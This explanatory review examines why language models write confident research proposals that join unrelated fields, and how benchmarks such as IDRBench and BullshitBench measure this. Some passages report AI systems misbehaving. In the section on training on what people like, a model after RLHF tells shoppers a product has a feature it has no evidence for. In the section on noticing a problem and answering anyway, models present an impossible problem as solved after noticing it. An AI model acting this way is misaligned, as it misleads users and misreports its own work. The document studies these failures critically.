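ResearchTown puts the model in a similar position, but in several stages. For each simulated researcher, the model reads abstracts of that person's publications and writes a first-person profile of 100 to 300 words. It then drafts one proposal per profile, using that profile and the abstracts of all the input papers. Finally, it merges the drafts. For the seven researchers in the *Viburnum* case, the model writes seven profiles and seven drafts, then merges the drafts once.

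Yu and colleagues print these prompts only in the version for machine-learning papers, so the wording for the cross-field cases may have differed. The printed instructions for merging include "Identify shared themes and common points among the proposals." That is sensible when the drafts are on roughly the same subject, but if two concern plant genetics and two concern star catalogues, the shared themes may be no more than "data", "calibration" and "environment". For the cross-field cases, Yu and colleagues print only the merged proposals, so it isn't clear whether the shrubs and the stars were first combined in a draft or in the merger.

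The five questions give the model even less opportunity to express doubt. They follow a Stanford guide to writing papers. People who use such a guide normally already have a problem and a result, but ResearchTown uses the questions to produce the problem.

| Question | Instructions in the prompt | What the question takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | State one research question and nothing else | The papers lead to a question worth asking |
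| Why is it interesting and important? | Discuss the effect on future research and possible applications | An answer would be useful |
| Why is it hard? | Say why simple approaches may fail | A better approach could succeed |
| Why hasn't it been solved before? | Identify gaps in earlier work and barriers to a solution | People failed to solve it, rather than having no reason to try |
| What are the key components of my approach and results? | Give a method, dataset, metric and expected outcomes | The method has something to measure |

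The question "Why hasn't it been solved before?" assumes the problem is solvable, so a direct answer has to explain why no one has solved it. The printed prompts don't include "these papers have no useful connection" as a possible answer.

The order of the questions probably makes this worse. The model must state its research question first, before it can consider whether the link works. That question then becomes part of the text from which it predicts the other four answers. After a question about calibrating star positions with genetic markers, the model is much more likely to write a paragraph on the difficulty of genomic data than to say that the idea makes no sense. Many models of 2025 and 2026 write out some reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to drop a bad idea before committing to it. GPT-4o-mini does this only when prompted to.

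The main tests of ResearchTown could not have shown whether the system writes proposals when no link exists. Yu and colleagues built 1,000 writing tasks from real machine-learning papers. For each task, they gave the system the papers that the hidden paper cited and information about its authors, then measured how closely the system's proposal resembled the hidden paper. In every task, human researchers had already found a way to connect the material, so "no connection" would always have been the wrong answer.

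### Replies to reviewers

Several of the cross-field proposals seem to have been revised after review. The child-welfare proposal ends by "addressing concerns raised in the reviews", and a proposal about the training data of language models promises a timeline "in the revised proposal". Yu and colleagues describe a stage in which simulated reviewers write criticism. They don't describe a step in which the model revises a proposal in response, but the wording strongly suggests that there was one.

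If so, the revisions improved the wrong things. The proposal on political language and white dwarfs gained a schedule, with first findings after six months and a full analysis after a year. The proposal on online abuse includes encryption and anonymous data. The child-welfare proposal provides for ethical access to records, but its equations still have no stated connection to the families. These additions would be reasonable in a sound project, and a reader may take them as signs of one, but they don't supply a linking claim.

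This outcome is fairly unsurprising given the printed instructions for reviewers, which list seven criteria: clarity, baselines, novelty, results, limitations, related work and technical detail. A determined reviewer could raise a missing link under limitations or technical detail, but no criterion specifically covers it. The instructions for finding weaknesses also include a warning not to be "overly strict", since an abstract may leave things out.

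### Phrases that fit any two fields

Another proposed cause is that models have learned stock phrases from real proposals and use them to connect topics whether or not a real link exists. The ten ResearchTown proposals do contain such phrases. Nine warn about "naive" approaches, all ten mention barriers, and eight explain how the "approach differs" from earlier work.

However, all three expressions are in the prompt, so the model was following instructions when it used them. They are therefore poor evidence about what it learned in training. They are also poor evidence of incoherence. Yu and colleagues had a model answer the same five questions from the introductions of real papers. They print the answers for four machine-learning papers, and all four sets contain the phrase "Naive approaches may fail".

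A different phrase supports the idea better. Nine of the ten proposals give too little interdisciplinary research as one reason for the lack of earlier work. The exception is the plan for solving equations, which had dropped its second field. The printed prompts don't mention interdisciplinary research, so the model may well have learned this explanation from papers and grant applications, although the unprinted cross-field prompts could also have suggested it. The same explanation can be given for any two fields that nobody has combined, even if there is no good reason to combine them.

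Some of ResearchTown's results suggest how much of a proposal depends on its sources. In one condition, GPT-4o-mini wrote proposals without seeing any papers or researcher profiles. The similarity scores below are averages over the 1,000 tasks. To calculate them, software turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with identical texts scoring 100.

| Answer | Similarity without sources | Similarity with papers and profiles | Increase |
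|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 36.2 | 64.9 | 28.7 |
| Why it is important | 52.5 | 73.0 | 20.5 |
| Why it is hard | 50.0 | 68.4 | 18.3 |
| Why it is unsolved | 45.1 | 65.1 | 20.0 |
| Approach and results | 46.5 | 66.2 | 19.7 |

Without any information about the hidden paper, the model wrote answers on importance and difficulty that scored 50 or more. The sources made the biggest difference to the research question and the smallest to the answer on difficulty. That fits the *Viburnum* proposal, whose convincing answer on difficulty had almost nothing to do with the link. But the comparison is rough, because the research question is one sentence and the other answers are paragraphs, and longer passages on the same general subject tend to have more in common.

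A related cause, so far conjectural, is the shortage of published negative statements. Botanists don't publish papers saying that shrub DNA has no effect on telescopes, so a model's training text, like the data in the citation studies, contains many successful combinations and few rejected ones. This could make "these fields are unrelated" an improbable continuation, especially under a methods heading.

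This may matter less than it seems to, because models can often answer questions that no text in their training data answers directly. For example, a model could work out from what it has read about telescopes that shrubs are irrelevant to them. A fair test would train two otherwise identical models, one of them with many added examples of experts rejecting a proposed link, and compare how they handle fields that appear in none of those examples.

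### Training on what people like

After next-token training, developers usually train a chatbot further on human preferences. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot's training then favours answers with high predicted ratings. A standard form of the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

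where $\pi$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before this stage, and $r(x,y)$ is the predicted rating of answer *y* to request *x*. The KL term measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. If the people who rate answers can't check a link between two fields, they may prefer a full proposal to a short refusal, and training will then favour proposals.

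*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of this worry. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard to whether they are true. In the experiment, a model helps a shopper who wants a product with a certain feature. The researchers controlled what information the model had about that feature in the cheapest product, and ran 1,200 scenarios for each of three conditions. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small model, claimed that the product had the feature.

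| The model's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is the closest to a cross-field proposal, because the model has no evidence either way and a positive answer pleases the user. Its answers expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of these cases before RLHF and in only 9.7% afterwards.

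The model had not simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues also put the matter to it as a multiple-choice question and took the probability of its first token as an estimate of its belief, *p*. They compared *p* with its claim to the shopper, *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", using the index

$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, more than it became confused about it.

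This is strong evidence that preference training can have such an effect, but weaker evidence that it explains bad proposals. The training rewarded immediate satisfaction in a shopping task. The same trained models changed much less on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, where four kinds of misleading language each became only about 8 to 10 percentage points more common. Another language model did the labelling, and the human raters who checked it agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

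Zhou and colleagues also report evidence that preference training may not be the full explanation. Recent small models trained only on next-token prediction, such as the base version of Mistral 7B, could also pick the intended answers to invented questions, so at least this kind of agreement about made-up content doesn't require RLHF. For proposals, the direct test would be to give the ResearchTown prompts to the same open model before and after preference training.

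### Correct definitions and wrong uses

GPT-4o-mini proposed correlating plants with stars, though it would very likely have said, if asked, that a correlation needs pairs of measurements. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues study this kind of gap between explaining a concept and applying it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

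The researchers then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could use it. The models were wrong about whether an example fitted the concept a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for random guessing. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, or to edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the verse didn't rhyme.

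When a language model uses a term correctly, that is weaker evidence that it can apply the concept than it would be for a person. People who can define a rhyme scheme can generally recognise one, so a reader who sees a proposal use "Fisher information" correctly in one sentence will tend to assume that the author could apply it to a social network.

In a further test, models judged their own examples in a separate session. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in under 2%, so the weakness varies a lot between models. The models in all three studies date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages don't necessarily describe models in late 2026.

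The 32 concepts include analogy, but as a literary technique. Under Gentner's theory, a scientific analogy has to match a system of relations between two sciences, which is harder than writing a good figure of speech. ResearchTown's proposal on writing styles borrows models of stellar motion and defines a "velocity" for language as the rate at which style changes. That carries over one relation, a change divided by a time. But a kinematic model of the Milky Way also describes how stars' velocities depend on their location in the galaxy, and the proposal names nothing in language that corresponds to location. This makes the analogy weak by Gentner's systematicity principle, although someone could perhaps improve it. Yu and colleagues call the idea creative, which may be fair, but one example can't show how well models handle scientific analogies in general.

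### Unable to see it, or not asked to look?

The two main possible explanations are that the model can't recognise when a link is missing, or that it could but the prompt doesn't ask it to check.

The evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that models detected a made-up concept more reliably when asked directly whether it was fictional than when a multiple-choice question was worded as if it were real. GPT-4o's assessment of its own verse is a similar case, as is the shopping assistant whose claims changed although its beliefs did not. In these cases the relevant information was available, and the task didn't bring it out. But the models that misjudged a quarter of the examples had been asked directly about each one. Even when asked directly, models also found fiction harder to detect if it came with a detailed paragraph. Both explanations are probably partly true, and their relative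 importance may differ between models.

An experiment could separate them. Researchers would need pairs of research topics that experts have sorted into those with a sound link and those without, matched for how distant the fields are. The sound pairs should be unpublished, because a model may simply remember that star-matching software works on whale sharks. The same model would then face each pair under three conditions, always in a new session:

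| Condition | The model can't recognise a missing link | The prompt doesn't ask it to look | Preference training favours a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five questions | Writes a proposal for every pair | Writes a proposal for every pair | Writes a proposal for every pair |
| The same questions, with "no valid link" as a permitted answer | Can't tell the pairs apart | Mostly rejects the unsound pairs | Still writes proposals for most unsound pairs |
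| Only the question of whether a valid link exists | Can't tell the pairs apart | Mostly rejects the unsound pairs | Mostly rejects the unsound pairs |

The sound pairs are essential, because offering "no valid link" as an answer might just make the model more negative. A simple score that guards against this is

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of sound pairs that the model accepts, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unsound pairs that it rejects. A model that accepts everything scores 0, and so does one that rejects everything. Suppose the new option leads a model to reject 90 of 100 unsound pairs. That looks like a great success, but if it also rejects 85 of 100 sound ones, *J* is only 0.05, and the model has become gloomier without becoming much better at telling the pairs apart.

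Researchers could also ask the model about the link again after it has written its proposal. If *J* is high before the proposal and low afterwards, the model's own fluent text has made the missing link harder for it to detect. Asking the model to reason first might help, but researchers should measure the effect of this instruction too, because Liang and colleagues found that it made empty rhetoric about 21 percentage points more common in GPT-4o-mini's advice to users.

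## Can language models tell which fields fit together?

IDRBench, a test of how well language models handle interdisciplinary research, closely resembles the last condition of that experiment, in which the model only has to decide whether a link exists. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues introduced it in *Understanding Large Language Models' Ability on Interdisciplinary Research* (2025) and released a larger version in September 2026.

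The larger version contains 335 interdisciplinary papers. Student annotators, from fourth-year undergraduates to second-year PhD students, picked out the references from different fields whose ideas each paper combined. A paper stayed in only if two annotators agreed. The chosen references form the "real" pairs. For every real pair, Shen and colleagues added about ten random ones, each made of two papers from different fields.

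One of the real pairs joins biology to communications engineering. The biology paper is about channelrhodopsin-2, a protein from a green alga that lets charged particles through a cell membrane when light falls on it. The engineering side covers sending data with light. The claim linking them is that a protein that turns light into electric current can act as a receiver. The paper that cites both sides describes a system designed around such a protein.

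In the idea-integration task, the model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers. It should answer "Yes" only if they could lead to a research idea that is interdisciplinary, feasible, novel and useful. It can also answer "No", which ResearchTown's five questions don't allow. It then adds a short reason and a confidence score.

### What an acceptance is worth

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from December 2024, accepted nearly all the real pairs in the September version and rejected about 42% of the random ones. That may sound like a useful filter. But suppose it goes through 100 real pairs and 1,000 random ones, and round "nearly all" up to all:

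1. It accepts all 100 real pairs.
2. It accepts 58% of the random pairs, which is 580.
3. It has now accepted 680 pairs, of which 100 are real. That is about 15%.

So even a model that misses almost nothing can be wrong about most of what it accepts. The result depends heavily on the base rate *b*, the share of sound cases among all the cases being judged:

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{b\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{b\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-b)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}$$

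As before, TPR is the share of sound pairs accepted, and TNR is the share of unsound pairs rejected. The table applies the formula to Gemini and to a hypothetical, much stricter model.

| Share of sound pairs | Sound among those Gemini accepts (TPR 100%, TNR 42%) | Sound among those a stricter model accepts (TPR 90%, TNR 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 95% |
| 25% | 36% | 86% |
| 9.1% (1 to 10) | 15% | 64% |
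| 1% | 1.7% | 15% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a given use. When a researcher asks about a hunch, the base rate may be fairly high, because the researcher has already thrown out many bad ideas. A program that pairs fields automatically does no such filtering, so it may well belong in the bottom row, where even the stricter model would be wrong about most of the pairs it accepted.

Gemini's rejections are more informative. If it accepts 98 of the 100 real pairs, it rejects 420 random pairs and only two real ones. Someone with a long list of candidate pairs could use it to remove two fifths of the bad ones while losing very few real ones, and check the rest some other way.

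The 42% figure needs some care, because Shen and colleagues tested each model with two prompts, one of which included three worked examples. Their results table gives Gemini 0.666 without the examples and 0.434 with them. These scores appear to be macro-F1. To get it, one calculates

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

once for the "Yes" answers and once for the "No" answers, and takes the average. *P* is the share of those answers that are right, and *R* is the share of the cases deserving that answer that received it. The worked example above gives 0.26 for "Yes" and 0.59 for "No", so the average is 0.42. That is close to 0.434 and nowhere near 0.666, so the 42% rejection rate almost certainly comes from the prompt with examples.

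Macro-F1 is also an awkward measure here because a program can outscore Gemini without finding any links. With one linked pair for every ten unlinked pairs, a program that answered "No" every time would score 0.48, compared with Gemini's 0.434. The score *J*, which adds the shares of linked and unlinked pairs identified correctly and subtracts 1, doesn't depend on the base rate. Gemini's *J* is about 0.42, and the program's is 0.

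### How much depends on the prompt

The original 2025 version of IDRBench had only 120 real pairs, but its results are detailed enough to calculate both rates for every model. The table shows six of the ten models. In each cell, the first number is the share of real pairs accepted and the second is the share of random pairs rejected.

| Model | No examples | *J* | Three examples | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
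| GPT-4o-mini | 54%, 99% | 0.53 | 68%, 99% | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 88%, 45% | 0.33 | 68%, 57% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 75%, 93% | 0.68 | 98%, 75% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 | 64%, 99% | 0.63 | 86%, 92% | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40%, 93% | 0.33 | 78%, 94% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73%, 92% | 0.65 | 77%, 78% | 0.55 |

All six models distinguished real pairs from random ones better than chance, and some did so quite well. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the *Viburnum* proposal, rejected 99% of the random pairs. It also rejected a third to a half of the real ones, so the 99% partly reflects a general tendency to reject pairs, but that tendency alone can't explain a *J* of 0.53 or more.

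Shen and colleagues suggest that some models accept many more pairs than others because of their developers' training goals. They sort the models by how readily each refuses requests, based on the developers' technical reports, and find that the ones trained to be helpful accept more pairs. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it and leave a quantitative study for later.

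A model's training also can't be the whole explanation. It is the same whichever prompt the model gets, yet adding three examples to the prompt nearly doubled the share of real pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted. Shen and colleagues write that examples had little influence on the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's drop from 0.666 to 0.434 in the newer version. Two of the three printed examples are answered "Yes", which may have pushed some models towards accepting.

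Gemini's rejection rate with examples was 75% in the original version and about 42% in the newer one. The larger set of pairs may explain some of the drop, but a rate that changes this much between versions is not a stable property of the model.

### Are the random pairs really unsound?

IDRBench labels most of its random pairs without expert review. Shen and colleagues assume that two papers picked at random from different fields won't fit together, because good combinations are rare. They checked 70 of the random pairs and estimated that 5.8% had the wrong label.

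That error rate is small, but it matters because there are so many random pairs. If 5.8% of the 1,000 random pairs in the example are sound, there are 58 more sound pairs. If Gemini accepted all of them, 158 of its 680 acceptances would be sound, or 23% instead of 15%. Seventy pairs is also a small sample, so the true error rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The general conclusion still holds, but the 15% is a rough figure.

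A benchmark that treats random pairings as mismatches would also penalize a model for recognizing a rare but excellent combination. In 2000, such a benchmark could have paired Groth's star-matching algorithm with a paper on whale sharks and counted "No" as the correct answer, although the algorithm was later adapted to identify individual whale sharks.

The real pairs have the opposite problem. Somebody combined the two papers and wrote about it, but this doesn't prove that the combination worked. A model could also do well by accepting every pair in which one paper describes a general machine-learning method and the other has data to use it on. For instance, one of the printed examples combines a study of blood vessels in the retina with a well-known image-recognition paper whose method works on almost any kind of picture. That rule is reasonable for method transfer, but it wouldn't help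 with the shrubs and stars, where the machine learning wasn't the problem.

Shen and colleagues did check whether models were using a simpler shortcut, picking papers on similar subjects. In another task, models ranked candidate papers by how well they would combine with a given one. These rankings correlated only at about 0.2 with a ranking by text similarity, so the models were doing something other than matching words. But the check did not cover the yes-or-no task.

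Giving the models full papers instead of abstracts made little difference in a test on 200 pairs, and four of the five models did slightly worse. Further training on IDRBench examples helped more. It raised a small Llama model's score from 0.664 to 0.796 on the cross-field pairs, but only from 0.539 to 0.569 on a harder set, in which the two papers of a bad pair come from the same field.

The models in both versions date from 2024 and 2025, so none of these rates describes a leading model of late 2026.

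### What the ratings of generated ideas measured

Shen and colleagues also had six people with postgraduate training rate 60 ideas that Gemini 2.0 Flash had written from pairs of papers. The abstracts averaged 3.96 for correctness and 4.13 for clarity on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers take these scores as a sign that the ideas were useful.

The scores are less impressive given what the raters had to judge. "Correctness" meant whether the abstract described an idea that integrated both papers instead of staying within one field. The *Viburnum* proposal might score fairly well, since nearly every answer mentions DNA and star positions. The instructions also told raters they didn't need to know the exact details of the papers' abstracts, but it would be difficult to check a linking claim without those details.

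Shen and colleagues don't say whether the 60 ideas came from real pairs or random ones. If the pairs were real, a sound link already existed, and finding it was much easier than deciding what to do with an arbitrary pair. We therefore can't use the ratings to judge how good Gemini's ideas are when the fields have no useful connection.

In a second, more informative study, researchers had a model pick out promising pairs of papers from the published work of 56 scientists in nine disciplines. They generated proposals from these pairs and sent them to the scientists whose papers they had used, who returned 80 ratings.

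| | Low (1–2) | Middle (3) | High (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Integration | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Interest | 37 | 13 | 30 |

These raters knew at least one side of each proposal very well, and they were much stricter. Half of their ratings for clarity were high, but more of their ratings for integration were low than high. We would expect this pattern if the proposals were better written than integrated, although 80 ratings are too few to be sure of the gap. A low score for integration may also mean only that the link between the fields was weak, not that it was false.

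### Questions that assume an answer

In IDRBench, the model must judge whether two papers fit together. In ordinary use, people often ask how to combine two fields without first asking whether they fit. BullshitBench tests how a model responds to requests based on unjustified assumptions. Its author is Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes.

The second version has 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense. According to the project's page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, 40 are about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev used 13 techniques to write them, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a mechanism where it doesn't belong.

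Three language models grade each answer, and the final score is the average of their grades. An answer gets 2 points for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 for raising a problem but still going along with the question, and 0 for treating the nonsense as valid. Arena tested 88 configurations of models and settings in early 2026, and the share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Model | Clear rejections |
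|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (several agents) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Much of the improvement is recent. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted at least half of nonsense prompts until late 2025. By September 2026, the leading models rejected 95% of them.

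GPT-4o-mini rejected 99% of the random pairs when the prompt asked whether two papers could be combined, but it clearly objected to only 2% of the nonsense questions. The tests aren't directly comparable, because Gostev wrote the nonsense questions to be deceptive and most random pairs are plainly unrelated. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by inability alone. It is consistent with the idea that GPT-4o-mini can often recognise a missing link but doesn't check for one unless prompted to.

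### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

More reasoning often didn't help. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis, compared 25 pairs of results in which the same model used different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised the score in eight pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in six. It helped Claude models slightly and hurt those from OpenAI and Google.

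In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) describes reading the reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote before it answered. The model often questioned the premise in one line, then spent 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. Gostev guesses that developers trained such models heavily on solving tasks and very little on turning them down. Similarly, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that models may present an engineering problem as solved even after noticing that it is impossible.

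Another explanation, from the critique, is that the scoring punishes long answers. With more reasoning, Claude's answers became 47 characters shorter on average, while other models' answers became 155 characters longer. Since the graders consider whether the rest of the answer obscures the objection, a longer answer can lose points even if it still contains the objection. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, so length could account for about 14% of the variation. Gostev's explanation could still account for much of the rest.

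One of the critique's own examples seems to support Gostev. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro began its answer to a legal question by saying that the effect it asked about was zero. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and based its answer on cognitive and signalling theory. The critique treats the second answer as a sign of deeper understanding, but the model seems to have drawn on more knowledge and still been wrong.

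The critique's main objection is that the benchmark doesn't separate detecting nonsense from refusing to engage with it. A model that detects the problem but tries to give a helpful answer anyway could get the same 0 as a model that detects nothing. The published scoring instructions partly support this objection. An answer gets 0 if it treats the nonsensical terms as a metaphor and proceeds, or if it offers the user something to act on and "doesn't challenge the specific incoherence". But an answer that challenges the incoherence and then proceeds should get 1 rather than 0.

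The graders don't always apply this generously. One question used the invented term "Fiduciary Intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that this was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system on it. All three graders gave the response a score of 0.

In the critique, a search of 3,242 failing answers for phrases such as "not a real concept" found them in 194, or 6%. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" brought the total to about 25%, but those words were more common in failing answers than in passing ones, so they are poor evidence that a model noticed a problem. Raising the scores of those 194 answers to 1 would move the average only from 0.77 to 0.78 for OpenAI's models and from 1.35 to 1.36 for Anthropic's.

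Reporting only the clear rejections as a "detection rate" causes a bigger distortion. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 chat scored 34% by that measure. But petergpt also lists 39 answers that partly challenged the question and 27 that accepted it, so the model raised some objection to 73 of the 100 questions. The 34% is a fair measure of how often the user gets a plain warning, but a poor one of how often the model noticed a problem.

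The stricter measure is arguably the right one for research proposals, because a reader given a four-step method will probably still start the work, such as collecting shrubs, even if the proposal mentions in one sentence that its fields may be unrelated.

### From nonsense questions to unsound proposals

A nonsense question and an incoherent proposal both use correct vocabulary in a familiar form, and both depend on a relation that doesn't exist. A model that reliably objects to nonsense questions would probably object if a user asked how to calibrate a telescope with plant genes.

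But BullshitBench contains no sensible questions, so it measures only the true negative rate. A model that rejected everything would score 100%. To tell whether a model can judge proposals, we also need to know how often it would reject good ideas like the whale shark study, which must have sounded odd at first. The benchmark can't show whether a leading model with 95% clear rejections resembles the stricter model in the base-rate table or also rejects half of all good ideas.

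The line between nonsense and a merely bad question isn't always clear either. One of Gostev's example questions is how much of the variation in how often software teams release new versions comes from their indentation style and how much from the length of their variable names. Claude Sonnet answered that nobody could meaningfully measure this. Gemini objected too, but then described both as good stand-ins for a team's engineering culture, which Gostev counts as giving in.

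The question is silly, but it has a unit of observation, the software project. Every project has a release rate, an indentation style and an average name length, so an analyst could calculate the correlations and might find some, but there is no reason to think that indentation affects releases. The *Viburnum* proposal has a worse problem, because its correlation can't be calculated. A model could learn to reject questions that sound silly without learning to check whether the data can be paired.

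The largest difference is that in BullshitBench the user supplies the premise, in a question short enough to examine as a whole, while in ResearchTown the model came up with the false link itself and surrounded it with hundreds of words. Added detail also made Zhou and colleagues' invented concepts harder to spot, so a high score on short questions may not carry over to full proposals.

Some unsound links also don't sound like nonsense to people outside the field. An astronomer might not have known of the soot chemist's objection about hydrogen, and the wording of a proposal would not have revealed it. To catch such an error, a model must know the relevant chemistry and be willing to object, but BullshitBench mostly tests whether a model is willing to object.

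## How well do generated ideas hold up when experts examine or test them?

Subject experts can catch errors that a test made of nonsense questions would miss, and experiments can catch errors that the experts miss. Few studies have used expert review or experiments to check ideas that join distant fields. Most of the best evidence concerns ideas within a single field, so it applies only indirectly to cross-disciplinary proposals.

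### Looking for a field to borrow from

ResearchTown started with a set of fields and had to find a problem for them. Idea-Catalyst, a system that Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration*, starts with a problem and looks for a field that might help. It works in six steps:

1. Split the user's problem into research questions, and write each one twice, once in the field's own terms and once without jargon. For a project on how people and AI work together, one jargon-free question was "When should control be exercised versus withheld?"
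2. Search the home field's papers, decide which questions are still open, and note the difficulties that remain.
3. For each of these, name a few outside fields that may have faced something similar, leaving out close neighbours.
4. Search each outside field in its own vocabulary. Keep the field only if most of the papers found are relevant to the jargon-free question.
5. Extract concepts from those papers and combine them with the home field's methods, explaining how they would help.
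6. Compare the resulting ideas in pairs and rank them.

The system chose psychology for the project on people and AI. One concept it retrieved was that people balance sticking to a goal against switching when conditions change.

Step 1 is close to Gentner's rule of dropping objects' attributes and keeping the relations between them, so a problem in computing can have a match in psychology. It also drops the details that decide whether a borrowed method will work. A jargon-free version of the whale shark problem might be "How can one recognise the same pattern in two pictures?" Groth's star-matching algorithm answers that question well, but the question leaves out the fact that a shark's body bends. Step 5 brings the details back and requires the model to explain how the combination makes up for each field's limitations. That explanation is only text, and no step checks whether the data from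 the two fields can be paired.

The procedure would probably still have avoided combining shrubs with stars, because a search that begins with errors in star positions is unlikely to lead to plant genetics.

Kargupta and colleagues tested the system on 400 papers whose authors had drawn inspiration from another field. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, received each paper's problem without its solution and proposed ideas. A second model then compared each idea with the published one. The table shows how often the second model preferred the generated idea, counting only each method's top-ranked idea.

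| Method | More novel | More useful | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks any field it likes | 13.5% | 35.5% | 30.5% |
| Model reads the home field's papers, then searches distant fields | 68.0% | 70.3% | 72.3% |
| Idea-Catalyst | 83.3% | 65.8% | 71.3% |

The paper's headline figure, a 21% gain in novelty, comes from comparing the last two rows, averaged over each method's top one, two and three ideas. For the top idea alone, the simpler method did slightly better on usefulness and overall.

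More surprisingly, the judge found Idea-Catalyst's idea more useful than the published one about two times in three. This may reflect how the judge was instructed to assess usefulness, rather than a small model outdoing researchers at their own problems. The instructions define usefulness as potential impact. Under them, a solution is not more useful just because it is more "direct" or "concrete", and an idea from a distant field may be less practical without being less useful.

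This rule takes away one of the main advantages of the published ideas, which researchers had to make concrete in order to carry them out. Concrete detail also lets a reader see whether a link works. There is a reason for the rule, since brainstorming goes badly if somebody rejects every idea that isn't ready to run. The judge could still have marked down plain nonsense, because the instructions also ask for a well-formed idea that addresses the problem. But the judge is a language model, and it may not make that decision reliably.

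Six PhD researchers also tried the system on problems from their own work. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the research questions 4.00 for relevance, but the final ideas only 3.22 for novelty and 3.00 for usefulness. They did not rate any other system's ideas for comparison. All six worked in machine learning, language processing or electrical engineering, so nobody from psychology checked what the system had taken from psychology.

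### Interest and distance

In a much larger study, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) asked senior scientists about ideas that involved their own research. Their system, SciMuse, is built around a network of 123,128 scientific concepts. The network draws on more than 58 million papers and connects two concepts if they appear together in a paper's title or abstract. For each idea, GPT-4 received the titles of recent papers by two researchers, usually with one concept from each. The prompt described the researchers as "eager to collaborate" and asked for a surprising project, on the assumption that a worthwhile one existed. It also told the model to criticise how naturally its draft ideas merged the two areas.

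The raters were 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society in Germany, nearly all in the natural sciences. They rated how interesting 4,451 ideas were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.40 and the most common score was 1. About a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or a 5.

Choosing pairs of concepts that a program predicted would attract many citations didn't raise the ideas' average score. Ideas built on those pairs averaged 2.35, compared with 2.45 for random pairs and 2.41 for paper titles alone.

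Interest in the ideas fell as the distance between the two researchers' fields grew. The rank correlation was −0.22, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in the rankings. The published graph makes the trend look much stronger because Gu and Krenn sorted the ideas by distance into 50 groups and plotted each group's average. Distance accounts for 73% of the variation between those averages, but averaging removed most of the disagreement between individual ratings.

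Even the weak trend is hard to interpret because each rater was one of the two proposed collaborators, so a more distant partner also meant an idea further from the rater's own work. Gu and Krenn point out that they can't separate a dislike of distant combinations from a preference for familiar subjects. They would need ratings from people outside the proposed collaboration to do that.

Interest ratings are also a poor measure of scientific soundness. A group leader may give a 1 to a project that would work but sounds dull, or a 5 to one with a flaw in the partner's field that the leader can't see. The low average also may not be due to the model, and perhaps busy scientists don't find most suggested collaborations very interesting. In a smaller comparison, seven PhD students wrote ideas from the same kind of material, with ten minutes per idea and no internet access. Six physics group leaders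 rated the students' ideas 2.47 on average, GPT-4's 2.50 and the newer GPT-5.2's 2.58. These differences are well within the margin of error.

### What happened when people carried the ideas out

The most direct way to test an idea is to do the research. The best evidence from such tests comes from two Stanford studies, both limited to natural language processing (NLP).

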